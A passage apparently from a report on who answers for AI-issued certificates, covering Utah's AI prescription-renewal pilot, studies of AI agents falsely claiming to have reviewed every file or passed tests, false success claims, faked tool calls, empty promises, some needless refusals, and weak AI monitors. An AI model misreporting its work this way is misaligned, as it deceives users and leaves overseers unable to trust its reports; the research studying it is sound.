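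The authority answers for what its software signs, mainly to browser makers. They decide which authorities to trust, require audits, and expect a public explanation when something goes wrong. They can withdraw their trust without going to court or proving that anyone lost money. In 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, to issue false certificates, including one for Google. Browser makers stopped trusting the company, which went bankrupt within weeks. In 2024 Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large authority, after repeated compliance failures. This is accountability in Bovens's full sense, with explanation, judgement and consequences, although no individual signed the certificates.

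Automation makes some errors much larger. In 2020 Let's Encrypt found a bug in the program that checks whether a domain's owner allows a given authority to issue certificates. The bug affected about three million certificates. Let's Encrypt revoked more than half within days but left many of the others in place for a while because revoking them would have broken working websites.

EU law provides a more general way for an organisation to certify through software. The eIDAS regulation, which governs electronic identification, reserves electronic signatures for people and gives organisations electronic seals instead. A university's server can seal thousands of degree certificates without anyone looking at them. If the seal is "qualified", meaning it meets the regulation's strictest technical requirements, courts presume that the document came from the named organisation and that nobody has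 altered it.

A qualified seal doesn't create a legal presumption that the document is true. It also lacks the legal status of a handwritten signature, which the regulation gives only to qualified signatures. The company with the AI review agent could therefore seal its safety certificate to give customers good proof of who issued it, but the seal wouldn't replace an engineer's signature if a rule required one.

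### Utah's prescription pilot

A prescription is harder to automate than a website certificate because the prescriber vouches that a drug suits a particular patient. Most American states' laws assume that prescriptions come from licensed humans, according to *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, an overview by the law firm Quarles. Utah has made an exception. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test an AI product under supervision.

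The first such test for prescriptions involves Doctronic, a telehealth company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) permits Doctronic's AI to authorise a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's existing prescription. The state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to act against the company for authorising renewals without a licence. It also promises not to discipline a Doctronic physician merely for being the named prescriber, as long as the physician has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Although the agreement is titled a draft, the parties signed it electronically in October 2025. It runs for 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more.

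Utah has changed who may issue a renewal, but its agreement with Doctronic leaves patients' legal remedies intact. Doctronic must also cover claims against the state agencies that arise from its work.

#### Which drugs, and how a renewal works

The agreement lists 192 drugs, but the state has since removed one, according to State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board. That is probably why Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* counts 191. The list includes birth control and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI can't renew controlled substances, start a new treatment or change an existing one, and Doctronic left out all injectable drugs. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, considers most of the drugs low-risk, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting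 with a new role for AI*. But the list includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding.

A patient first proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle. The software matches the name and checks for a more recent prescription through Surescripts, a national network for electronic prescriptions. It then asks about the condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent laboratory tests. If the answers fit its clinical guidelines, it sends a pharmacy a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal marked as coming from an AI. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. The patient and the pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any point.

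Physicians' involvement is meant to shrink as evidence accumulates:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone out |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Under the agreement, the first stage covers 250 patients in total. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes it as covering 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would mean far more review.

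#### The first five months

The pilot went live in January 2026, and in May the state published results for its first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The state's data sheet gives two figures for how often physicians agreed with these recommendations, and some reports cite one while others cite the other. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, which quotes the data sheet, says that the first physician agreed in 91% of the cases and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 9%, which a second physician then reviewed. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) reproduces the other figure, 97%, which is the share of the AI's renewal recommendations that at least one of the two physicians agreed with.

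The 91% figure is a better guide to how often one physician would have signed. The second review could only raise the rate of agreement with the AI, since apparently no second physician reviewed renewals that the first had approved. Still, the second physician usually sided with the AI, and the state told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

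The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, and in 31% of these the physician thought the AI had been too cautious. The state welcomed this because unnecessary caution in a new system mostly causes delays.

These results are encouraging but limited, because the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The state has since started an independent evaluation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report at about three months, noted that nobody had reported a serious safety incident but that the state had no robust evidence of benefits yet. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards substantially limited the risk to typical users.

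A clean record over 250 patients wouldn't prove much about rare harms. If each patient has a chance *p* of serious harm, the chance that *n* patients all escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that seriously harmed one patient in 85 would therefore have about a 5% chance of getting through the first stage's 250 patients without an incident. And since a physician checked every renewal in that stage, the record would show how well the AI and the physician worked together, not how well the AI would do alone.

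#### Who pays for a bad renewal

Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* advertises medical malpractice insurance, which the company describes as the first policy of its kind for AI. The agreement requires Doctronic to have adequate financial resources but doesn't require insurance. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. The state later listed changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among its improvements to the pilot. Mello notes that courts haven't settled who is liable for errors like these, mostly because no one has brought such cases. A patient harmed by a bad renewal could therefore sue Doctronic, and its insurer might pay, but the outcome would be hard to predict.

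#### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses, and look for side effects and new interactions, and that patients who go without this may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. (An Associated Press story, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), dates the letter to March.)

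The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, and that the state could modify or cancel it if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory. This answered the demand for suspension reasonably well, but the board's argument was about what would happen once physicians stopped reviewing every case. The American College of Physicians focused its own letter on that concern, urging the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed that they were safe. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

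Doctronic has a good reply to the board in its proposal, where it claims that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical interaction with the patient, or by working through a standard set of questions. If that is right, the AI may examine some patients' circumstances more thoroughly than the physician whose signature it replaces. But as Stanford Law School points out in its summary, a doctor who insists on seeing a patient before renewing a prescription may also notice an unrelated problem. A patient who never needs to come in loses that chance.

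#### The autumn expansion

In October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots that could eventually run without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026). August AI will authorise routine refills and Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy, though neither pilot had started by 8 October. The third, from Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's pilot because its AI issues a patient's first prescription.

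ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments to adults with acne that isn't severe. The AI can choose only from treatments approved beforehand. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews the results daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases.

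When Doctronic's AI renews a prescription, a licensed person has already decided that the patient should take the drug, and the software certifies that it is still appropriate. Nolla's patients have no earlier human decision behind their prescriptions. Utah seems to have compensated by choosing a condition and a set of drugs for which a mistake is unlikely to do much harm. It also required 100 pre-approved cases instead of 250. Mello had warned that people who accept one use of AI in healthcare often end up allowing far more than they intended, and the state told the medical board it had around 40 more proposals to consider.

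Utah's power to experiment is limited because it can waive only its own laws. In an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology, law professor Sara Gerke asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal approval. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought permission from the Food and Drug Administration.

### Why some certificates need a person

One could explain these rules by who bears the loss, by whether anyone can undo an error, or by whether software can check the claim. The cases compare like this:

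| Document | Who mostly bears the loss | Can anyone undo an error? | Can software check the claim? | Who issues it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel sign-off | The project and its users | Partly: developers can remove the code, but copies stay in use | Hardly | A person |
| Arbitration award | The party that should have won | Rarely: courts seldom reopen the merits | No | A person |
| Website certificate | Visitors to the site | Partly: the authority can revoke it | Yes | An organisation, through software |
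| Electronic seal | Whoever relies on the document | It depends on the document | Yes, for origin and alteration | An organisation, often through software |
| Utah renewal | The patient | Partly: a physician can stop the drug | In part | Software, once physicians stop pre-approving |

Who bears the loss does not fully explain which certifications require a person's signature. A false certificate usually hurts somebody who had no say in how the issuer worked, whereas a company that lets its purchasing agent order too many parts bears the loss itself. But software issues website certificates, even though a false one can expose thousands of strangers' passwords. In arbitration, a human still has to sign even though both parties have agreed to use the software. Harm to outsiders may be a good reason for somebody to answer for a certificate, but that can be an organisation.

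Reversibility explains slightly better which certifications require a person's signature. Courts rarely correct an arbitrator's factual mistakes, so it makes sense for a person to review the award before it is issued. Utah started with prescription renewals that last at most 90 days and drugs that are mostly safe. Website certificates expire within months, and browsers can reject them sooner. But revoking a certificate doesn't recover a stolen password. Kernel developers can remove a bad patch fairly easily, at least before it spreads, yet nobody proposes letting AI agents sign patches for that reason.

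The rule that best fits these cases is that a person must sign when software can't check the claim. The authority's program can check directly that a server has published the right code, and a seal guarantees little beyond origin and integrity. No comparable test exists for whether a developer has the right to submit some code or whether a builder was entitled to stop work, so a person has to exercise judgement, or at least accept responsibility.

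Software can check only part of what a renewal in Utah's pilot certifies. It can verify that a prescription exists and that the drug is on the list, but much of its information about side effects depends on what the patient says. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, and the state has since listed better use of records among its improvements. Even with those records, no mechanical test can confirm that the drug still suits the patient. Utah instead compares many of the AI's judgements with physicians' and relaxes its supervision if they agree often enough. Such agreement is evidence that the system is generally reliable, which can justify trusting it, as with a pressure gauge, but it doesn't confirm that any particular renewal is right.

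This also suggests that the company could reasonably issue the review agent's certificate under its own seal if the only claim is that the software opened every file, since a log could confirm that. To certify that the product is safe, which a log couldn't confirm, the company would need either a qualified person's judgement or a long record of tests comparing the agent's judgements with such a person's.

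Some signature rules may require a person only because legislators wrote them when only people could do the work. Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that companies seeking a waiver would argue that lawmakers probably never intended to block AI products. That argument is fair for a rule whose only purpose was to get a form filled in correctly. But medical licensing also gives physicians something to lose, and a waiver removes that whether or not the legislature ever thought about AI.

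### When people sign by habit

All of this assumes that the person who signs has read the draft. A reviewer who sees hundreds of good drafts in a row will be tempted to approve the next one without reading it, and a signature given that way adds little beyond a name.

There is good evidence that people sometimes sign off on decisions with little review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged the claims, and the doctors signed the denials. Cigna disputed the account, but it is hard to see what a doctor could learn about a patient in that time.

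People who check an AI's work before signing can still defer to it too much. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. So even a conscientious expert may miss the errors that the signature requirement is meant to prevent.

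Utah's early results point the other way. The first reviewers declined to approve 9% of the renewals the AI recommended, so they were evidently not approving everything by habit. But they knew the state was watching and the numbers would be public. Their rate of disagreement after two years of routine work would be more informative but still ambiguous, because it would fall if the reviewers stopped paying attention or if the AI improved.

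An institution can test whether people review what they sign by putting deliberate errors in some drafts. If an arbitrator signs a draft award that deliberately misreads a contract, that suggests the arbitrator didn't review it carefully, which the Association couldn't learn from counting revisions. The Association would need to stop that award from being issued. The kernel's rule that contributors must be able to defend their code allows a similar check, since a maintainer can ask about any line and find out whether the person who signed understands it. Parties to the Association's arbitrations can't do the same because they never see the draft and so can't tell how much the human arbitrator changed.

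Checking fewer cases properly may also be better than signing all of them. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 renewals should wait for more information, which is roughly the share where neither of Utah's physicians agreed with the AI. A tired physician who signs all 1,000 but notices one problem in ten will catch three. A physician who carefully reviews a random 100 and notices nine problems in ten will also catch about three, and can fairly estimate how many problems remain in the rest. But the sampled patients already have their drugs, whereas the tired physician stopped three renewals in time. Sampling seems clearly preferable for a cream that might irritate the skin, but the choice is much less clear for a blood thinner. Utah's agreement applies the same sampling rate to both.

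A person's name on a document is misleading if nobody reads the document before it goes out. Under Utah's agreement, a renewal can carry the name of a physician who never examined the request, and the state has promised not to discipline the physician for this. The promise is fair to the physician, who would otherwise risk a licence over decisions that software made. But a patient who sees a doctor's name on the label will probably assume that a doctor made the decision. It would be more honest to put Doctronic's name on the label, as an electronic seal would, and to use physicians' names only on renewals they have read.

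## How often agents' reports and promises are true

A person who signs for an AI agent's work often has little evidence of what the agent did beyond its own report. Several 2026 studies compared such reports with records of the work. One of them covers a case similar to that of the review agent that certifies it has read every file.

### Claims to have read everything

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. The three code tasks are to audit a billing service's security, review cloud infrastructure, and decide whether a payments service is ready for release. In the other two, the agent vets 240 mathematical proofs or turns 519 documents into a work plan for a software team. Eight of the twelve models tested were proprietary and ran in their developers' own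 coding tools. The other four were open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

The prompts asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review and didn't encourage exaggeration. Each proprietary model could take in all the files for a task at once, so it didn't have to skip any for lack of room.

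The researchers counted a file as touched if a tool, including search, had shown the agent at least one line that appeared in no other file. Seeing only the file's name did not count. Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%.

Another AI model then compared each of these 774 reports with the list of untouched files. In 409 reports, the agent explicitly and falsely claimed a complete review. In 213 it didn't mention the gap, and in 152 it admitted it. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading, which make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The judging model repeated each verdict eight times and was unanimous in 91% of cases, which shows that the verdicts were consistent but not that they were right.

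Some of the false claims were extreme, such as Claude Sonnet 5's report that it had read all 240 proofs in full when it had touched only one. Other reports were misleading but contained no false statements. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them. The agents could always have reported honestly, as Claude Opus 5 did in one run when it said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called the unread ones in the largest folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

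Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed completeness missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew that the files still needed checking.

### What a claim of completeness is worth

Suppose the manager in the review example receives a certificate saying that the agent has read every file, and knows only that it came from a run like these. The agent falsely claimed completeness in 409 runs and touched every file in 366 others. At most 47% of its claims of completeness were therefore true (366 of 775), and the share was lower if it didn't make the claim in all 366 complete runs.

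The last column below repeats the calculation for individual models.

| Model | Runs | Touched every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention a gap | Falsely claimed completeness | Most that claims of completeness could be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 55% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 55% |
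| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 33% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 0% |
| All twelve models | 1,140 | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 47% |

Among incomplete runs, the share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 has the highest ceiling in the last column because it seldom said outright that the work was complete. It usually didn't mention the gap, so a manager would have had to notice that it hadn't claimed to be finished.

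The true figure is probably below 47%, because that count includes runs in which the agent touched every file but didn't claim to have read everything. It also treats touching a file as reading it, which is generous. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol reported reading all 240 proofs when it had seen only 57% of their lines. If reading a file means seeing every line that the researchers could trace to it, only about 220 runs qualify, and the ceiling falls to 220/629, or 35%.

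Neither number is much of a guide to other kinds of work. Smyth and colleagues chose demanding reviews because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mostly by testing Claude Opus. The share of claims that are true also depends heavily on how often agents finish. If agents completed 95 of every 100 easier reviews, and falsely claimed completeness in about half of the rest, as they did here, up to 97% of their claims would be true. The agents would be no more honest about unfinished work, but their false claims would rarely harm the manager.

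Getting agents to finish more often is therefore worthwhile even if it doesn't make them more candid. In another experiment, Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models 600 times with instructions to delegate part of the work to subagents (agents directed by the main one) and 600 times with delegation forbidden. Delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 and raised the share of planted defects reported from 50% to 70%. Of the incomplete reviews, 94% were misleading with delegation, compared with 81% without it, and Smyth and colleagues reasonably conclude that delegation did not improve honesty. But the number of misleading reports still fell from 276 to 183, and the maximum share of completeness claims that could be true rose from 55% to 81%.

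Even agents that had read every file missed about a third of the defects. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve, it often restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified that every step was justified.

### Reports from ordinary work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from developers' real sessions with coding agents against records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). The rate for individual claims is lower, because a report can contain several. Yang and colleagues don't state that rate, but the accuracy figures for their error detector imply that roughly one claim in five was unfaithful.

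They also sorted 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user objected. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The tests had really passed, but the agent had uploaded the code to the wrong place, so it never reached the request it was meant for. Someone who checked only that the test results were genuine would have accepted this report. Resolving such problems took users an average of 4.3 further messages.

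Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions from the same collection and found that a report typically mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions. Some omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a report contained about four claims. More troublingly, when agents departed from their announced plan, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than what they had done. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any of them.

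### False success and the AI judge

A company that receives thousands of reports from agents may want a second AI model to check them. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (June 2026), Advani tested how well this works for detecting what he calls false success, where an agent says it has completed a task but the system's records show otherwise. For example, an airline's AI agent might tell a customer that her refund has gone through when the database contains no refund.

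Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from eight families of models, in which the agents failed 1,730 times. The agents falsely claimed success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and about 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks. The simulated telecom customer could check the system's state independently, which may have reduced false claims, but Advani is cautious about this explanation because only one of the three settings worked that way. On a separate set of app-based tasks, older models such as GPT-4o recorded success in 75.8% of the failures for which they recorded any verdict.

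These percentages describe failures, but most of the customer-service conversations succeeded. With 8,146 real successes and 616 false ones, the calculation used for OverclaimBench shows that up to 93% of the claims of success were true. A customer therefore has much better reason to believe these agents than the manager has to believe the reviewers. But a customer whose refund never arrives gets no warning that the agent's claim was false.

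The AI judges were bad at telling false successes from real ones. Advani scored each judge by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. None of the five judging models scored above 0.65 with any of the several kinds of instructions tested. The judges tended to treat confident closing language ("your refund has been processed") as evidence that the agent had finished. Giving them the full task specification hardly helped. In the app-based tasks, where the agents wrote no closing message, the judges seem to have treated long sequences of operations as a sign of success.

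A simple statistical classifier, trained on the words in past conversations, did better than the AI judges. If a company could review 10% of conversations, the classifier would find 72% of the false successes, while the best AI judge would find 13%. But half of the classifier's alarms would be false, and it would need new examples for each kind of business.

Advani's judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models appear to be better at this. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the work records and asked only whether the report contained any unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of them. With a detailed guide to the kinds of error to look for, it found 87.0% and raised fewer false alarms. Their task differed from Advani's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a company that relies on an AI checker should evidently tell it what to look for. A weaker checker can be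 very lenient. In a hand-checked sample, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's AI adjudicator accepted 37 of the 63 claims for which a human found no support in the log.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

Whether or not software can really promise anything, users plan around sentences such as "I'll remind you tomorrow". Tang and colleagues measured how often agents make empty commitments, the promises that nothing in their set-up can carry out. They wrote or collected 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent, and tried them in five set-ups:

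- a chatbot with no tools;
- an agent with basic tools, such as a clock and a document search, that can't act later;
- the basic tools plus a scheduler;
- the basic tools plus a memory that lasts between conversations;
- the basic tools plus a way to pass requests to human staff.

Four small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of responses when they had no tools and no information about their own limits. Most failures were empty promises, but in 8.7% of responses the model falsely claimed to have done something, such as setting a reminder. Giving the models a scheduler cut the failure rate to 14.8%, while memory and human staff helped less. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of responses without tools, mostly because it said what it couldn't do or told users how to do it themselves.

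GPT-6.1 Sol also graded all the responses, including its own, which somewhat weakens the comparison. It graded more strictly than human annotators would have. Counting every disputed case as harmless lowers the small models' failure rate to 31.5%, which is still high.

Tang and colleagues tried three fixes on the small models. They told the model what it could do later, added explicit rules about when to call a tool and when to decline, or had a checker flag bad replies for the model to rewrite. The changes below are in percentage points. Failures are a share of all responses, while needless refusals are a share of responses to requests the agent could have fulfilled.

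| Fix | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Add explicit rules | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Without tools, no refusal is needless, because the agent can't fulfill any of the requests. With a scheduler, the explicit rules caused about four needless refusals for every three failures they prevented. That might still be a fair trade, since a user who gets a refusal can set an alarm on her phone, while a user who relies on an empty promise may miss the rent. Checking and rewriting replies looks better on both measures, although it raised needless refusals by 5 points when the agent had memory instead of a scheduler. It also requires an extra check of every reply, and it only stops the agent from promising a reminder, without setting one.

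The rates are high partly because every request in the test invited a promise. Tang and colleagues estimate that chatbots made about 0.4 empty commitments per 1,000 replies in chat logs from 2023 and 2024, after correcting for false alarms.

### Intent, human error and newer models

None of these studies shows that an agent meant to deceive anyone. Smyth and colleagues check only whether the report conflicts with the agent's own transcript. They suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, because graders can't tell finished work from a convincing claim that it is finished. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading. The manager's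 loss is much the same whatever the cause, but intent would matter if she sued for fraud.

The studies also didn't give people the same tasks, so they can't show whether agents report less honestly than employees would. An employee with 519 documents to read by the end of the day might also skim them without saying so. Human professionals do certify things without adequate grounds. In 2023, inspectors from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors pick many audits for their riskiness, and an audit with too little evidence may still reach the right answer, so this figure isn't directly comparable to the agents' results. But it's a good reason not to assume that a statement signed by a human would have been true.

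Developers have released newer models since OverclaimBench, but progress on honesty is uneven. Digital Applied (2026), summarising a safety report by Anthropic, puts the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 100 OverclaimBench runs, so a good score on one kind of report may be a poor guide to another. Anthropic describes the newer Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models", because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. A company would need to test the version it uses, on the kind of work it will certify.

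### Records that the agent doesn't write

The manager could avoid much of this uncertainty by asking for a record the agent had no part in writing. If the files are on a server, the server can log each one as the agent opens it. The company could then certify that its agent opened every file on a fixed list between two dates, and attach the server's log.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, says that before anyone looks at the evidence for a claim about an agent, the company must specify the policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. An auditor can then find the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. The claim "Our agent is safe" can't be audited because it specifies none of these things.

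Zhao's main example is a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders with an attachment. The agent keeps a signed log of its emails, and every entry shows a valid approval. But the agent might have sent another email without approval and left it out of the log. The log would look the same either way, and its signatures would verify, so under any sound rule, that log alone can't support the claim. A separate log from the mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, would reveal the extra email. If the log of approvals is complete, a single email without approval would contradict the claim.

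The review certificate is easier to support in one respect. The company knows which files it asked the agent to read, so an auditor needs only one reliable log entry for each, whereas nobody knows in advance how many emails an agent will send. But if the agent writes the log, it could list files it never opened, and signing the log wouldn't reveal this.

How independent the record has to be depends on who is relying on it. A manager who trusts her own company but not the model could use the log kept by the harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its actions. Even these logs need protection. Smyth and colleagues, who relied on transcripts of this kind, cite an investigation of one hacking incident in which at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked tool calls.

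A customer also has to worry about the company, which controls the harness. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running agents and found that in all of them only the harness wrote the record. Readers could often tell from such a record what had gone wrong in a run, but even the best reader noticed only half of the researchers' alterations to it. When readers also had a second record, kept outside the harness, they could compare the two to see what was missing or added. Zhao cites an experiment in which cryptographically linking log entries exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while an outside log exposed all of them.

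Relying parties therefore have good reason to treat a certificate backed by an independent log differently from one backed only by the agent's word. If the log covers every file, the manager can accept the claim that the agent opened them all, much as she would accept a delivery company's tracking record. If she has only the agent's word, she should use it to decide what to check, and anyone who signs relying on it should know that they are vouching for something nobody has verified. As evidence like this becomes better known, a manager who sues for negligent misrepresentation may find it harder to show that she reasonably trusted an unsupported report, and the company may find it harder to show that it took enough care in issuing one.

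An independent log can confirm that an agent opened a file, but not that it reviewed the file thoroughly. In 17.8% of the OverclaimBench runs that opened every file, the agent read fewer than half of the lines. A server could also record how much of each file it sent, which would expose the most superficial reviews, but that record wouldn't show whether the agent noticed a faulty step in a proof.

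## Identity credentials and tracing an agent to a responsible principal

A supplier can have a complete record of everything an agent wrote and still not know whom to bill. Jake Moffatt could tell whose chatbot he was using because it was on Air Canada's own website. A supplier who gets an order by email from what appears to be a manufacturer's purchasing agent has less to go on. Contract law attributes the order to the person or company behind the software, but the supplier has to identify them and, if they deny the order, prove that it was theirs.

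When two programs trade with no person available to confirm details, as a sales clerk might by calling the manufacturer, they need something that software can check, such as a credential. A credential is a cryptographically signed record of who an agent is, whom it acts for or what it may do.

### Three signed records

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for outsiders to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another, or give an app access to their calendar without sharing their password.

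For the purchasing agent, the scheme would work roughly like this:

1. A purchasing manager logs in to the manufacturer's identity system, which signs a record of who she is.
2. The agent has its own record, with a unique identifier and details such as what it can and can't do.
3. The manager signs a grant that links the two records. It lets this agent order components from approved suppliers, for up to 50,000 euros per order, until 31 March.
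4. The agent sends all three records with its order, and the supplier's program checks the signatures, the date and the limits before accepting.

The order for 500 units, priced at 40,000 euros in total, passes. If the agent misreads the production plan and orders 5,000 units, the 400,000-euro price exceeds the limit, and the supplier's program can refuse the order before any contract forms. An instruction in the agent's prompt to spend no more than 50,000 euros is much weaker protection, because the agent might ignore it and the supplier never sees it.

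The grant also helps the supplier, since the manufacturer would struggle to disown an order that falls within limits its own manager signed. But an order within those limits can still be a mistake, such as an order for 500 units when the manufacturer needed only 50.

A record of the agent's limitations can matter as much as its spending limit. South and colleagues imagine a physician whose text-only AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal opens the patient's whole file, including a video assessment that the agent can't process. The agent makes a diagnosis from the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the agent's credential had listed its limitations, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

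### Acting as the user or for the user

Many agents have no credentials of their own. People commonly give them their personal or work passwords instead, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A supplier can't distinguish an agent logged in as the purchasing manager from the manager herself. If the agent orders 5,000 units, the records will show that she placed the order, and she may have trouble proving she didn't. A manager who did place a foolish order can also blame the agent.

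*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), published in October 2025 by the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, recommends that agents stop impersonating users and act openly on their behalf. Software proves it has permission by presenting a token, which is a small signed file. An impersonating agent's token names only the manager, while an on-behalf-of token names the manager as the "subject" and, say, "purchasing agent 7" as the "actor". OAuth's standard for exchanging tokens already has fields for both. When both are named, the manufacturer can cancel agent 7's access without locking out the manager, and a supplier can ask for a person's confirmation when an agent places an unusually large order.

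Existing standards handle this well inside a single company, where one identity system issues the tokens and controls the services that accept them. They work less well when an agent deals with strangers, as the purchasing agent does. South also points out that some agents bypass the controls tokens provide by operating a web browser directly, clicking buttons as a person would.

Consumer agents are harder still because a shop has little or no control over a shopper's software. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is at an early stage. NIST thinks people will keep handing over their passwords unless the secure method is just as easy, which seems right.

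Anyone who copies a valid "bearer" token can use it, so NIST recommends tokens that expire quickly and work only for software that also holds a matching private key. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a key proves only that someone possesses it, not who is operating the agent or whether someone has replaced the agent's code. The paper proposes checking the operator's biometrics and attaching a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an outsider confirm that the registered program ran but keeps the program's private details hidden.

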